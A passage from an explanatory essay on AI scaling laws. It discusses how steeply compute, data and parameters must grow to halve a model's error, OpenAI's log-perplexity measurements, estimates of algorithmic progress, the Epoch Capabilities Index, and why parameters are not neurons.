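| 1 trillion times | 25% |

In Toby Ord's analysis for Forethought, the other resources needed grow similarly steeply. Data grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th, so doubling accuracy takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. Computer scientists generally regard polynomial growth as manageable, but the powers they meet are rarely higher than 3. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the error once by increasing computation a millionfold. A second halving would take another millionfold increase, and a third would probably be out of reach.

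The exponent depends heavily on L₀. On OpenAI's graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as computation grows a millionfold. If L₀ is zero, the reducible error has halved. If L₀ is 1.7, for example, the reducible error has fallen from 4.3 to 1.3, or by more than two thirds. The exponent is then about 0.087, and halving the reducible error takes only 3,000 times the computation.

The curve in the Chinchilla study, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, bends away from a power law, and Ord takes the bend as a sign of even worse scaling. But the curve would also bend if the error had a floor above zero, even if the reducible error (the part above the floor) followed a power law exactly. Improvement in the error has to slow down as it nears the floor, whatever is happening to the model's abilities.

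### The models of 2025 and 2026

For several years, developers used far more computation for each new generation of models. According to Forethought, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

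One reason was physical. Continuing the trend would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. Making models 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he considered unrealistic. The other reason was that researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same amount of computation.

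OpenAI has since published its models' losses on one fixed set of text, its own internal code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes this loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a common measure of progress. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a loss of L means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki describes |
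|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

The rise from 37% to 47% seems small compared with the change in what the models could do. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows. If he is right, the millionfold increase in resources needed to halve the error greatly overstates what greater ability requires.

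But the loss in the table only partly explains those abilities. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly improves performance without lowering the loss. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. The progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, so a graph of ability against loss would show an almost vertical jump.

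The measurements are also open to question. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Microsoft has shown, however, that models from different companies can be compared. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, in the same range as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

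OpenAI hasn't published how much computation these models used to reach their losses. Outsiders therefore can't plot the models on a scaling law or tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better methods.

### Intelligence as a logarithm

In *Three Observations*, Altman describes a logarithmic relationship between intelligence and resources, where resources include training data as well as computation. The relationship is a rule of thumb, and he doesn't define the unit of intelligence. Whether the scaling law supports it depends on that unit.

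Write E for the reducible error, so that E = a · C^(−α). Taking logarithms gives

−log E = α · log C − log a

If intelligence is defined as −log E, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of intelligence, and Altman is exactly right. If it is defined as accuracy, 1/E, computation grows as the 20th power of intelligence, as Ord describes. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the result again depends on the choice of scale. Ord and Altman disagree about whether the curve is good news, but not about the curve itself.

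Ord accepts that steep costs can make business sense if a model's value rises quickly with its quality. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* tests this using the length of task a model can complete. A person paid by the hour earns twice as much for a task that takes twice as long. If customers valued a model's work the same way, doubling the task length would justify at most doubling the computation. The commenter thinks this is too simple, which seems right, because someone who can finish a month-long project is usually worth more than many people who can each do only an hour of it.

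### How quickly better methods cut the cost

Altman also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His example, which Willison (2025) quotes, is a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over 15 to 18 months, that is a 28- to 55-fold fall per year, far more than his general figure. Prices are a poor measure of the hardware a model needs, though, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or a company accepts a smaller profit.

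Estimates of the computation itself are lower. Forethought credits better algorithms with cutting the computation needed threefold each year, which is an older estimate by Epoch AI. Developers were also using four times as much computation each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. At that rate, the millionfold increase that halves the error takes between five and six years, compared with nearly 13 years from better algorithms alone.

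Two studies from late 2025 show how uncertain the threefold figure is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated algorithmic progress to be higher than earlier estimates, but broadly consistent with them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. It tested the main innovations on small models and added others from published work, but together these accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, or at most 1.5 times a year.

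Most of the missing gain depended on model size. Around 2017, researchers began to replace the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two have different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows as the models get larger. Once they allowed for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

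The result counts against Ord's view that better algorithms reduce the resources needed by a constant factor and leave the scaling unchanged, because at least one design change made the curve less steep. But Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in scaling for many of the other innovations they tested, so most improvements may be the kind Ord describes.

### What Epoch's Capabilities Index can show

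Ho and colleagues' method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, fitted so that the gap between them best predicts the model's score. This works much like the Elo system in chess. Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale's zero and unit by convention, fixing the scores of two reference models.

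The index can track progress over many years because new benchmarks can replace old ones once models reach full marks on them. According to Epoch's figures from September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam reports Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. By that rule, a rise of 14 points a year would make the tasks about seven times as long each year.

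If effective compute also grew twelvefold a year, each tenfold increase in it added about 13 points, so compute grew exponentially with the score. But on the same figures, effective compute grew roughly in proportion to task length raised to the power of 1.3, which is not far from linear.

This calculation is rough because the twelvefold figure comes from older models. Developers don't publish how much computation they used for their closed 2026 models, so the index has reliable ability scores for these models but no computation figures to compare them with. The index also compares models that differ in size, design and training, so it can't isolate the effect of more hardware.

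The task lengths are uncertain too. By the rule of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of about four hours at 80% reliability, whereas OpenAI's models managed about 15 minutes on the company's own research tasks in July 2026. Naam accepts that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable, but the sixteenfold gap makes it hard to treat either figure as a general measure of how long a task AI can do.

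### Why more neurons might help

The scaling laws describe how performance improves with size, but not why. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discusses the reason in *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* on Astral Codex Ten. More neurons can store more information, but that doesn't seem to explain performance on a typical IQ question, which asks people to complete a pattern within a minute and hardly relies on memory. Someone who practises on thousands of such puzzles stores far more patterns than a gifted person who has seen none, and still does worse.

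Alexander's best guess is that minds have more concepts than neurons. A network handles this through superposition, spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. If 1,000 concepts each use ten neurons in a network of 100, each neuron helps represent 100 concepts on average. With 1,000 neurons, the average falls to ten. Less overlap should mean less interference, so a person or machine could search longer for an answer before noise obscures the problem.

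Alexander quotes a friend who gives a more mathematical explanation. A network has to approximate a complicated function, and a larger network has more pieces to build the approximation from, just as many short line segments can follow a curve more closely than a few long ones. If the network has more pieces than it needs, many different combinations will work, so training is more likely to find one that does.

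The line segments also suggest why progress might be so slow. For a smooth curve, the error shrinks with the square of a segment's length, so halving the error takes only 1.4 times as many segments. If a function has d separate inputs, n pieces have to cover d dimensions, so the side of each piece shrinks as n^(−1/d) and the error falls as n^(−2/d). With 26 inputs the exponent is 1/13, the same as for parameters in the 2020 scaling law, and halving the error takes 8,192 times as many pieces. Language doesn't literally have 26 inputs, and a network can do better than a uniform grid by putting more pieces where the function is complicated. Still, the example shows that ordinary geometry can make the number of pieces needed grow steeply, though only polynomially, as the error shrinks.

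Alexander's explanation is plausible for both brains and machines. It gives a reason to expect that more neurons help, but doesn't predict how much each additional neuron adds.

### Why parameters are not neurons

Astral Codex Ten treats an AI's parameter count as related to its number of neurons, but the two are only loosely related. A parameter is the strength of one connection, so its nearest equivalent in a brain is a synapse. If every unit in a layer of 1,000 connects to every unit in the next layer of 1,000, those connections have a million parameters. Doubling the size of both layers gives four million. If a network grows only by widening such layers, the 8,192-fold increase in parameters that halves the error requires only about 90 times as many units.

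The units are also much simpler than living cells. Naam observes that an amoeba, which is smaller and simpler than a human neuron, can hunt and remember where it found food, while the simulated neurons of his day only added up their inputs and fired. Neurons can also influence their neighbours through electric fields, without a synapse. Naam admits that some of this detail may be irrelevant to thinking. Until someone finds out how much of it matters, no one can reliably convert a neuron count into a parameter count.

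In a scaling law, C is the total computation used to train a network, whereas a neuron count gives the size of a finished brain. A trained network needs far less computation to answer one question. The closest equivalent to C for a person would be all the energy the brain uses while growing up, which is about 4,400 kilowatt-hours at 25 watts for 20 years.
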